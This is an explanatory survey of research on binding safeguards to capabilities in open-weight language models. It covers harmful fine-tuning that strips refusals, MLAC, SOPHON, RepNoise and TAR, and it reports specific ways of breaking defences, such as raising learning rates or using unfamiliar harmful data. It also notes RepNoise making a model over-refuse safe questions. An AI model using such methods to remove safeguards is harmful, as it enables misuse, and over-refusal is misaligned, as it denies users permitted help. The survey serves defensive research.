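# Binding Safeguards to Capabilities in Open-Weight AI Models

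## Why safeguards come off while capabilities stay

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Examples include Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families of language models, which write text and code. Developers usually train such models to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and some try to keep hazardous knowledge out of them. A safeguard is a property like these, trained into the parameters to limit harmful use. Developers can't control the files once they are public. Anyone with a copy can train it further and publish the result, which is called a derivative.

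A little further training usually removes a model's safeguards but leaves most of its abilities intact. Since 2022, researchers have tried to bind the two so that removing the safeguards also damages the model. The problem has become more serious as models have become more capable. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) notes that makers of closed models have warned of approaching dangerous capability thresholds, and that the best open-weight models are only several months behind closed ones.

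### How training changes a model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input text to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the weights. For each token in a training text, the software computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The gradient is a list of how steeply the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. One training step moves the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. The step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate.

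Pretraining applies this rule to enormous collections of text and gives a model nearly all of its knowledge. Alignment comes afterwards. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a refinement that teaches the pretrained model to follow instructions and to refuse unsafe ones.

Fine-tuning is more training of the same kind, on a smaller dataset chosen for a purpose. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as finding the change in weights Δθ that minimises the sum of −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ). Here uᵢ is a user's message, sᵢ the standing instructions that precede it, and aᵢ the answer that the model should learn to give. The formula rewards only fitting the new answers, with no term to protect earlier refusals or knowledge, so it does not alone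 explain why the model loses its refusals but keeps most of its knowledge.

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to some of them. For a table of weights W, it learns two thin tables, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a correction of rank 16 needs only 131,072. This saving makes fine-tuning feasible for individuals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts both methods as fine-tuning because the security risk comes from changing the parameters, however it is done.

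### The first measurements

Harmful fine-tuning is further training on harmful examples to remove a safeguard. In 2023 Qi and colleagues tested how much fine-tuning it takes to undo alignment. They gave models 330 harmful instructions and measured the share of answers that a judge model gave the highest harmfulness score. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, raised this share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat, ten examples, in five gradient steps, raised it from 0.3% to 50%, and a hundred examples raised it to 80%.

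In a second experiment, the same team trained both models on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers not intended to make models less safe. The harmfulness rate still rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally led to larger increases.

These models are old, but newer ones show the same effect. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight newer chat models on harmless data in 138 separate runs. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. When they used LoRA on seven of the models, with three random seeds each, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs and a set of programming instructions did so in 15 of 21. School mathematics problems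 and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact. Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did on the two models where they compared the methods.

### Why refusal is the fragile part

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) offers an influential explanation. It compared aligned models with their pretrained originals, token by token, and found that the two differed mainly in how they began an answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its answers to harmful test requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers forced its pretrained original to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmfulness rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The original had already learned in pretraining how to continue a text that starts with a refusal, so alignment only needed to make that opening likely. Fine-tuning can quickly reverse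 such a small change. In the researchers' test, six gradient steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that pretraining gives a model both general knowledge and an internal representation of harmful content, and that alignment adds a route from this representation to a refusal. They fully fine-tuned two models on 100 harmless examples. Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, but its MMLU score fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Ten examples of refusals then brought the attack success rate down to zero.

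Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Copying the aligned model's internal state at the last layer into the fine-tuned model recovered 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had held over compliant ones. But the last layer's state almost entirely determines the next word, so the copy was almost certain to have this effect.

In a better test, Cao and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones in each aligned model. They then applied the frozen probe to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 fine-tuned models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, the probe's separation of the two classes fell to a median of 38% of the original in models whose refusals had weakened,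 compared with 87% in models whose refusals had held. The models that refused less often therefore still had internal states from which a probe could detect harmful requests.

A rival account, in *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025), treats the loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old task while learning a new one. Standard remedies for forgetting reduced the loss, and replaying stored refusals during fine-tuning worked best. Replay would help under either account, because it trains the model to refuse. For harmless fine-tuning of models up to 32 billion parameters, the probe results do rule out the version of the forgetting account in which the model no longer distinguishes harmful requests from others.

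*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically how harmless fine-tuning can damage refusal, even if refusal depends on a few directions among billions and the first updates may miss them. Near the aligned weights, the loss of alignment is approximately ½ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the change in the weights and the matrix F measures how sharply the model's safe behaviour responds to movement in each direction. A few directions have a large effect and most have very little. Because the fine-tuning loss is curved, its gradient turns as training proceeds and can push the weights into the sensitive directions. Under the paper's conditions, this movement grows at least as fast as t², where t is the training time. The loss of alignment grows with the square of the movement, so at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling a short run multiplies this lower bound by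 sixteen. The result applies to early training and assumes that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss is coupled to the curvature described by F. It explains how a safeguard can collapse suddenly, but it does not prove that every harmless dataset will cause a collapse, and training on the mathematics problems mostly did not.

### What counts as a successful attack

A model that complies with every harmful request but can no longer reason is of little use to anyone, so both harmfulness and general capability need to be measured after an attack. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), a survey and retest of defences, defines a loss for each. Harmful loss is the average prediction loss on answers that fulfil harmful requests, and capability loss is the same average on ordinary tasks. The attacker wants both to be low. Each loss can be low or high, so there are four possible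 outcomes.

| After the attack | Capability kept | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | The attacker wins | The attacker holds a harmful but poor model |
| **Not harmful** | The safeguard held | The attack failed and spoiled the model |

An entangled safeguard is one that nobody can remove without also losing general capability, so the top left cell stays out of reach. One failed attack is not enough to show that a safeguard is entangled. When Hossain and colleagues tuned an attack on Qwen3-8B for harmfulness alone, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell from 59% to 18%. Qwen3-8B has no special defence, and the drop came from the careless attack rather than the safeguard. When they limited the relative drop in accuracy to 10%, another attack still reached 0.89 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

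How much capability a model can lose before it counts as "lost" rather than "kept" is a matter of judgement. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, an attack on a Zephyr-7B model with a defence named CTRAP raised its harmfulness from 0.028 to 0.521 and lowered its capability from 0.574 to 0.501. That is a relative capability loss of about 13%, so the attack fails under a 10% limit and succeeds under a 15% limit. The model's capability before the attack matters too. With another defence, VAA, the same model never exceeded 0.069 in harmfulness and ended at a capability of 0.378. But its capability was only 0.425 before the attack, against 0.664 for the undefended model. Most of the loss relative to the undefended model was therefore present from release and affected every user, whether or not they tampered with the safeguard.

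### Who removes safeguards, and with what budget

Hossain and colleagues distinguish accidental from malicious tampering. In 2023, Qi and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which someone fine-tunes a model into a school tutor. That user may trust the model's original alignment and never check whether it still refuses harmful requests. Such a user follows a standard recipe and would welcome a fix, such as mixing a few refusals into the training data. A determined attacker tries many recipes, keeps the best and skips any protective step. A defence may therefore prevent most accidents and still fail against the first competent attacker.

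The usual threat model concerns this second person. The attacker has the weights and chooses the data, the loss, the learning rate and the length of training, and the only common restriction is the compute budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) assumes that the attacker will not spend a significant fraction of the compute used for pretraining, because that much compute could train a model without safeguards from scratch. The paper gives 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. The argument justifies the upper bound well enough, but it gives no reason to stop at 500 steps, which is several orders of magnitude lower. Tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights, therefore means little unless the attacker and the budget are specified.

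### Two routes and two kinds of cost

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, and defenders can try to prevent either. An anchoring defence is meant to keep harmful loss high however the attacker trains, so that fine-tuning can't make the model harmful. A self-destruction defence allows harmful loss to fall but is meant to make capability loss rise as harmful loss falls. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) presented the first self-destructing models as a way to make misuse harder.

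*Self-Destructive Language Model* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) describes a training method that aims to make harmful fine-tuning damage a model's general capabilities. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and g_c the gradient of capability loss. A small fine-tuning step against g_h, with learning rate η, changes capability loss by about −η(g_h · g_c). The method trains the two gradients to point in opposing directions. If they do, their product is negative, and a step that lowers harmful loss raises capability loss. Before any attack, the trained model scored 45.0% on MMLU, against 45.8% without the defence. However, the approximation holds only near the released weights, and an attacker can add ordinary text to the harmful examples so that training lowers both losses together.

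Rosati and colleagues distinguish two strengths of resistance in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024). Under strong resistance, the model never passes a chosen threshold of harmfulness, however long the attacker trains it. Under weak resistance, it eventually passes the threshold, but only after many training steps, and the defender hopes the attacker runs out of money first. They also ask that a defended model keep its ordinary performance and remain easy to fine-tune for harmless tasks. They warn that if the defence hinders harmless fine-tuning, people with no harmful purpose would have good reason to undo it.

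Weak resistance raises the removal cost, the effort needed to produce the first derivative without the safeguard. A capability penalty is the general ability that a derivative permanently loses because its safeguard was removed. One person bears the removal cost once. If the work takes $10,000 of computing and 10,000 people download the result, it comes to a dollar each, and less with every further download. The capability penalty doesn't shrink as more people download the derivative, because every copy has it. If further ordinary training restores the lost ability, the loss wasn't permanent and that training is part of the removal cost, since one person can do it and share the result with everyone.

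## 2022 to early 2024: the first models trained to resist harmful tasks

Research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning began with small text and image classifiers. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022) proposed task blocking, under which a released model should perform well on the tasks its developers intend and adapt easily to them, but be of little help to anyone adapting it to a chosen harmful task. One of their examples is a government adapting a language model to identify dissidents. Earlier proposals to prevent misuse had mostly restricted who could obtain a model, whereas task blocking would leave the weights public and make them harder to adapt to the harmful task.

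### Making a pretrained model no better than a blank one

A pretrained model lowers the cost of almost any project that starts from it, because the user needs less data and less computing than someone starting with random weights. Task blocking aims to cancel this saving for the harmful task, so that an attacker gains nothing from the released model. In simplified notation, Mitchell and colleagues define the saving in data as

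E(n) = M(θ, n) − M(θᵣ, n),

where θ is the released weights, θᵣ is a set of random weights, and M is the best score the attacker can reach from those weights with n training examples. If 100 examples take the pretrained model to 75% accuracy and a random one to 60%, the saving is worth 15 points. A perfectly blocked model has a saving of zero or less. For attackers with plenty of data, the paper also defines a saving in computing: the extra work that random weights would need to reach the same score. The experiments covered only the saving in data.

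The protection this offers depends on how hard it is to train a model from scratch. That would mean paying for pretraining with a modern language model, while a simple classifier costs very little to train. The defender also has to name the harmful task in advance and have examples of it.

### Meta-learned adversarial censoring

The training method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), reverses model-agnostic meta-learning, a technique Chelsea Finn and colleagues introduced in 2017. That technique searches for starting weights from which a model can perform well on a new task after a few training steps. MLAC, which Finn also helped develop, searches for starting weights that make the blocked task hard to learn.

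The model's body turns a text into a list of numbers, called a representation, and its small final layers, called heads, turn the representation into an answer. Each round of MLAC runs as follows.

1. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker trains a copy of the model on the blocked task for K steps.
2. After each step k, the software measures the copy's loss ℓₖ on other examples of the blocked task. It also measures the original model's loss on the wanted task, ℓ_d.
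3. The outer loop changes the original weights by the rule θ ← θ − η∇(ℓ_d − (1/K)Σℓₖ). This lowers the loss on the wanted task and raises the loss that the attacker will have after training.
4. The outer loop also strengthens the simulated attacker, by adjusting its starting head and learning rate so that its losses fall.

The term ℓ_d is needed because the easiest way to stop the attacker is to damage the whole network. It forces the outer loop to preserve whatever the desired task requires.

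The outer loop's gradient differs from that of ordinary training because the attacker's final weights depend on the starting weights. Suppose the attacker takes one step on a loss L, reaching θ₁ = θ − α∇L(θ). By the chain rule, the gradient of L(θ₁) with respect to the original weights is (I − αH)∇L(θ₁), where I is the identity matrix and H is the matrix of second derivatives of L at θ. H describes how the attacker's gradient changes with the starting weights. The outer loop can therefore search for weights from which following the gradient doesn't help the attacker, not just weights at which the model currently performs badly.

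When a task has two classes, the outer loop can raise the attacker's loss by making the model confidently give the wrong class every time. An attacker could then get a perfect classifier by swapping the two labels. To prevent this, MLAC fits the best linear correction to the copy's outputs before measuring each ℓₖ. The correction undoes any such swap, so the outer loop can raise the measured loss only by removing information about the task.

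### The test on biographies

Mitchell and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small version of Google's 2018 language model BERT. The data were short professional biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender. The researchers wanted the model to identify professions but resist learning to identify gender. With the original texts, even a network with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining gave almost no advantage that MLAC could remove. The researchers therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their".

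After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, simulated attackers fine-tuned the model on 20, 50, 100 or 200 biographies labelled by gender. Each attacker tried 50 training recipes of up to 1,000 steps and could use the full evaluation set to choose among them. This favoured the attacker, since someone with only 20 examples would have far less data for comparing recipes. The researchers repeated the procedure six times with different data and random seeds.

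At all four sample sizes, the protected model learned to identify gender about as poorly as a network with random weights. Adversarial censoring, an older technique that removes information about gender from the representation but never simulates fine-tuning, had no visible effect on accuracy after the attack. MLAC without the inner loop or the linear correction is the same as adversarial censoring, so the comparison is good evidence that simulating the attacker matters. Sixteen inner steps were enough to bring accuracy close to the random network's, even though the real attacks could be sixty times longer. The linear correction helped only a little.

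The protected model also classified professions better than an ordinary BERT-tiny that had learned the task from a few examples. But MLAC had trained it on professions throughout, so this result is weak evidence about its other abilities. The paper does not establish whether the model would still adapt well to new harmless tasks, which was half of the original aim. It also does not test attackers with thousands of examples, for whom even random weights might be a good enough starting point.

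The outer loop's objective was later found to be a weakness in larger models. Tamirisa and colleagues adapted the approach to modern language models in 2024 and found that simply maximising the attacker's loss made it explode in the first few simulated steps but left it low afterwards, so an attacker who kept training would soon overcome the defence.

### Non-transferable learning and its gap

Image researchers had meanwhile approached the problem from the side of intellectual property. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Transferable Learning*, wanted a company to be able to sell a model that works only on authorised kinds of data. They trained it to do well on a wanted domain, such as one collection of images, and badly on a blocked one. Their loss is

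L = L_S − min(β, α · L_A · L_dis),

where L_S is the loss on the wanted domain, L_A is the loss on the blocked domain, and L_dis measures how far apart the model's representations of the two domains lie. The constant α sets the weight of the second term, and β caps it so that it can't overwhelm the first.

The distance term was meant to make the block harder to undo by fine-tuning. Without it, the model might fail on the blocked domain only because of its last layers, which a user could repair with a few labelled examples. But training never simulated such a repair. According to *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024), later studies of non-transferable learning mostly measured how badly a model did on the blocked domain as released and neglected what happened after fine-tuning.

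### SOPHON

In *SOPHON*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to close this gap with what they called non-fine-tunable learning. They wanted the protected model to keep its performance on the original task, and fine-tuning it for the blocked domain to take at least as much effort as training a new model. They assumed that the attacker may know about the protection and use any fine-tuning method.

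SOPHON alternates between two training loops. The first, called fine-tuning suppression, simulates an attacker who trains a copy of the model on the blocked domain for 50 rounds, with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes. SOPHON adds up the copy's errors over all the rounds and changes the original weights to increase the total. The second loop takes an ordinary training step on the original task to repair the damage. SOPHON repeats this pair of loops 800 times. To reduce computation, it leaves out the second-derivative term that MLAC uses, so it approximates the attacker's training more roughly.

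The researchers found that training often broke down if they maximised the usual classification loss. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct class, that loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the correct class's score has size 1 − p. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the gradient grows from 0.5 to 0.99, so the updates get larger as the model nears the goal of failing the task. SOPHON instead minimises −log(1 − p), called inverse cross-entropy, whose gradient has size p and shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01 over the same range. An alternative loss pushes the model to give every class the same probability. It needs no labels, but it blocks every classification task on those images, while inverse cross-entropy can block one task, such as guessing race from faces, without blocking others. The researchers used the two losses more than 200 times and saw no breakdown.

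Their main test used CAFormer, an image classifier with 54 million weights, trained to recognise ten easy classes of photographs. They trained it to resist learning CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, then fine-tuned it on those pictures for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). A new model trained from scratch on the same pictures reached 62.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

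| Accuracy on the blocked pictures after fine-tuning | All weights | New last layer, then all weights | New last layer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretrained model | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable model | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON model | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

Non-transferable learning thus gave no protection once someone fine-tuned all the weights, whereas the SOPHON model's accuracy stayed near chance. The protection lowered its accuracy on its original task from 99.6% to 96.2%. Across five types of network, accuracy on the blocked pictures never exceeded about 18% under the standard fine-tuning recipe.

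The value of such a block still depends on what an attacker can do without the model. Deng and colleagues blocked a model from recognizing handwritten digits, and it reached only 11.8% accuracy after fine-tuning. But a model trained from scratch reached 98.4%, compared with 99.0% for the ordinary pretrained model, so an attacker who trained from scratch would lose only 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

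The team also protected a diffusion model, which generates images by learning to predict and remove noise. The suppression loop trained the model to predict zero noise on images of faces, the blocked category. A model that always predicts zero has a loss of about 1, and the protected model started at 0.990. After 20 epochs of fine-tuning on faces, its loss was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for a model trained from scratch. The protected model's loss was still falling when the test ended.

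### Longer fine-tuning and a retest

The standard recipe in these tests used one optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. With optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight separately, the SOPHON classifier began to recover after about ten epochs. Deng and colleagues ran these attacks for 30 more epochs, and two of the three raised accuracy on the blocked pictures to 75.6% and 78.8%. That is 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch and roughly half of the advantage that pretraining normally gives. By the team's own definition, the attacker had partly succeeded. They point out that this took 40 to 50 epochs, about ten times as many as the three or four needed to train from scratch, but for small image models that is still a modest amount of compute.

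Another result suggests that SOPHON sometimes hid knowledge of the blocked task rather than erasing it. In fine-tuning runs with very low learning rates, accuracy fell to about 1%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. A model can do that much worse than chance only if it still has information about the right answer. Inverse cross-entropy permits this because it is lowest when the correct class gets zero probability. SOPHON has no counterpart to MLAC's linear correction.

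In *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025) retested SOPHON and four other methods on an older type of network, VGG-13. The wanted and blocked domains were two image collections with the same classes. Attackers had a tenth of the training data and up to 50 epochs. Fine-tuning all the weights raised the SOPHON model's accuracy on the blocked domain from 24.8% to 72.9%. Before any attack, the protected model scored 69.5% on the wanted domain, compared with 88.2% for an undefended model.

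The conditions of this retest were unfavorable to SOPHON. The two domains were so similar that an undefended model scored 65.7% on the blocked one without any fine-tuning, and SOPHON's protection was weak from the start. The retest doesn't overturn the original results on CAFormer, but it shows that they depended on the network and the data.

Applying either method to larger generative models required more than scaling it up. Tamirisa and colleagues had to modify both MLAC and SOPHON substantially before they could compare them on a language model. *Patronus* (2025), which presents a later defence for text-to-image models, argues that non-fine-tunable learning does not carry over readily to such models because they have several components and extensive knowledge from pretraining.

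### Hard to adapt, but not self-destructing

Despite the name "self-destructing model", neither MLAC nor SOPHON trained the model to lose its other abilities under attack. Both methods were anchoring defences, and an attacker who got past them could expect to keep those abilities. When Stanford HAI described MLAC for a general audience in 2023, it claimed only that a repurposed model would behave much like a randomly initialised one on the harmful task.

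In the retest by Hong and colleagues, CUTI-domain, a successor to non-transferable learning, seemed to self-destruct under one attack but not another. Fine-tuning all the model's weights on images from the blocked domain left accuracy on that domain at 8.8% and cut accuracy on the wanted domain from 85.1% to 10.1%. A different attack, which used only images from the wanted domain, raised accuracy on the blocked domain to 61.0% and left accuracy on the wanted domain at 81.3%.

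With SOPHON, even a direct fine-tuning attack that raised accuracy on the blocked domain to 72.9% lowered accuracy on the wanted domain only from 69.5% to 68.0%. Methods that deliberately tie general ability to the safeguard, using opposed gradients, followed in 2025.

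## 2024: noising harmful representations and training against simulated attacks

In 2024, two research groups worked on the problem in chat models with seven or eight billion weights, more than a thousand times as many as the BERT-tiny model in the MLAC experiments. Representation noising, or RepNoise, disrupts how a model internally processes harmful text, without simulating an attacker. Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR, trains a model against simulated attackers, as MLAC did.

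### How RepNoise works

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers uses the output of earlier layers to compute a list of numbers for every token. These numbers, called activations, form the model's representation of the text. *Representation Noising* (2024), by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, builds on earlier findings that safety training leaves a model's representations of harmful material in place and only bypasses them. An attacker's fine-tuning then only has to reconnect what is already there. The researchers wanted to remove the representations as well, so that an attacker would have to rebuild them.

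Their training data came from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm. They took 10,000 harmful questions and paired each one's harmful answer with a refusal or another safe answer. In simplified notation, the method minimises

L = L_safe + a · L_noise − b · log L_harm,

where a and b set the weights of the second and third terms.

- L_safe is the usual prediction loss on the safe answers. Keeping it low preserves the model's refusals and its fluency.
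- L_harm is the prediction loss on the harmful answers, which the minus sign tells training to raise. The software applies the model's final output step to every layer's activations, as if that layer were the last, and averages the losses. The model therefore can't satisfy this term by changing its last layers alone. The logarithm keeps the term from swamping the other two.
- L_noise is the distance between the model's activations on harmful answers and random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

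The distance in L_noise is a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. Let h and h′ be activations on harmful text, z and z′ be samples of noise, and k be a similarity score that falls towards zero as two points move apart. The squared distance is the average of k(h, h′), plus the average of k(z, z′), minus twice the average of k(h, z). When the activations have the same distribution as the noise, the averages cancel and the distance is zero. The software computes this distance at every layer.

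The harmful and safe answers respond to the same question, so the method excludes the question's tokens from L_noise and L_harm. Otherwise, training would damage the model's understanding of harmful questions, which it needs in order to refuse them.

If the noise term reached zero, the activations for a text on forging cheques and for a text on picking pockets would look like draws from the same random distribution. Nothing in them would indicate which text produced them, so later layers would have no basis for predicting the next word. This follows from the data processing inequality, I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z), where X is the text, Z the activations, Y the prediction, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Z reveals nothing about X, neither can Y. An attacker would have to retrain the early layers to extract useful features again before the later layers could use them.

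This reasoning applies to the model at release, but fine-tuning changes the weights that compute Z. The noise is also less complete than the formula implies. In a modern language model, each layer adds its output to a running total that carries earlier information forward. RepNoise acts on each layer's output before that addition, so some information about the text can still pass through.

Rosati and colleagues also give a theorem approximating the probability that training leads from the released weights θ₀ to harmful weights θ*. The approximation is exp(L(θ₀) − L(θ*)), where L is the loss on harmful text, multiplied by a factor for how easily training can reach θ*. They conclude that the weights hardest to make harmful are those whose activations contain the least information about harmful text. They drop the randomness of training and a term for how gradients spread out in the derivation,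 and they concede that the second omission could matter a great deal. Another problem is that the first factor, as printed, grows with the starting loss, which would make harmful weights easier to reach. The support for RepNoise therefore comes from its experiments.

### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

The main attacks trained the model for one pass on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates. A classifier trained on BeaverTails then scored the model's answers to new harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). Every model in the table scored 0.05 before the attack.

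| Attack | Undefended | RepNoise without the noise term | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 examples, rate 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 examples, rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 examples, rate 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 examples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 examples, rate 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

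Raising the loss on harmful answers helped against the weakest attack but barely helped against the others. Adding the noise term kept the score at 0.13 or below throughout. Training the model on 10,000 more refusals, without either term, gave no protection.

These figures describe the defender's best case, because the defence had trained on the same examples as the attacker. The researchers therefore repeated the test after leaving whole categories of harm, such as violence or privacy violations, out of the defence's training data. Attacks with 1,000 examples from an omitted category raised the defended model's score to at most 0.14, and the undefended model's to between 0.40 and 0.81.

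RepNoise only slightly reduced the model's general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 46% to 45%, and it learned five harmless tasks, such as turning a restaurant description into structured data, as well as the undefended model did. But it became more cautious. On a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, full compliance fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because the model mixed partial refusals into its answers.

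### The limits that the researchers conceded

The strongest attack in the table used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵. At roughly four times that rate, one pass through the same 10,000 examples raised the defended model's score to 0.74, about as high as an undefended model's. A higher learning rate needs no extra data or computation. A second pass through the data at the original rate also broke the defence.

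Rosati and colleagues found that an attack with 10,000 examples took 26 minutes on four graphics processors, while applying the RepNoise defence took just under two hours. An attacker who didn't know which settings would work could try a dozen in about five hours. RepNoise made the safeguards harder to remove, because the settings that worked on the undefended model stopped working, but a short search was enough to overcome it.

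The defence also depended on training with data similar to the attacker's. When the team attacked the BeaverTails-defended model with 100 questions and answers based on HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful questions that covers similar subjects but differs in wording and some categories, the score rose to 0.74. The same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples reached only 0.06. Adding 230 other HEx-PHI examples to the defence lowered the score after the HEx-PHI attack to 0.01. Defenders can therefore fix a gap once they find it, but they remain exposed to attacks that use kinds of data they never collected.

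Small changes to the defence's training also undid it. Doubling the learning rate, or making two passes through the data instead of one, left a model that scored 0.74 or 0.78 after the strongest attack in the table. Some changes to the random seed, which fixes the order of the data and other chance elements of training, had a similar effect. The main results used seed 42. The paper lists scores of 0.75 and 0.77 for two other seeds after the same attack, although its text describes one of them as holding up well. The paper also swaps the symbols α and β between its main formula and its algorithm, which makes the published settings harder to reproduce.

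Harmless fine-tuning also reduced safety, and it did so more in the model defended with RepNoise than in the undefended one. When Rosati and colleagues repeated the Alpaca test by Qi and colleagues, the undefended model's score on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 rose from 1.02 to 1.68, while the defended model's rose from 1.16 to 2.13. They nevertheless judged that RepNoise defended against this fine-tuning. Both models' final scores were fairly low.

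### Evidence on what the noise removes

Two experiments tested the claim that RepNoise works by removing information throughout the network. In the first, the researchers froze some of the model's 32 layers while applying the defence. Freezing the first ten left no protection, and even the weakest attack in the table raised the score to 0.73. Freezing about a dozen of the last layers made almost no difference. The defence evidently depends on changes early in the network, whereas training only to raise the loss on harmful answers had mostly changed the last layers.

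The second experiment is less favourable. The team trained linear probes to tell harmful answers from safe ones using the activations at each layer. The probes did significantly worse on an early version of RepNoise than on the original model. On the version behind the main results, which resisted attack better, their average accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points lower than on the original, a difference that could be due to chance. Writing a harmful text takes much more information than recognising one, so RepNoise may have removed information that the probes did not measure. But the better defence removed less of the information they did measure, which counts against the team's explanation.

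### Collapse under some attacks

RepNoise is an anchoring defence, meant only to make harmful behaviour harder to relearn. Its loss has no term designed to make the model lose general ability when someone attacks it, but some defended models lost this ability anyway. When Rosati and colleagues applied RepNoise to the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 and to four Qwen models, many scores after an attack were close to zero, and they report that such scores often came from models that could no longer write coherent text. One attacked Qwen model, asked about stealing corn from the roadside, produced a sentence in which corn was "considered stolen by people who are eating corn".

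The breakdowns followed no consistent pattern across learning rates. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the defended model lost its fluency when the attack's learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁵ or 7 × 10⁻⁵, but kept it at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 9 × 10⁻⁵. The undefended model remained fluent at all four rates. An attacker could discard the broken models and keep a working one. The researchers did not measure general ability after the attacks that succeeded, so their results can't establish whether a model made harmful this way would also lose some of that ability.

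### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

TAR again uses MLAC's inner loop of simulated attacks and outer loop of corrections. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mainly to protect unlearning, training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. They measured that knowledge with WMDP, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, where guessing scores 25%. The questions test expert knowledge close to hazardous knowledge but don't ask for hazardous details.

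Training proceeds as follows.

1. The defender first installs an ordinary safeguard, which need not resist tampering. For unlearning, Tamirisa and colleagues used a method they call random mapping. It assigns each token a fixed random direction and trains the activations on hazardous text to point that way at every layer, while ordinary text keeps its usual prediction loss.
2. The software picks a simulated attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model for 64 steps. For biosecurity there were six attackers, with different data and learning rates. Two of them trained on ordinary text before switching to hazardous text.
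3. At intervals along those 64 steps, the software measures a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the attacker has not used. One run thus stands in for many attacks of different lengths, which saves a great deal of computing.
4. The software also measures a retain loss on ordinary text, using the original model before the attack.
5. It changes the original weights to lower both losses, discards the attacked copy and starts again. The main experiments repeated this 750 times.

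As a formula, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

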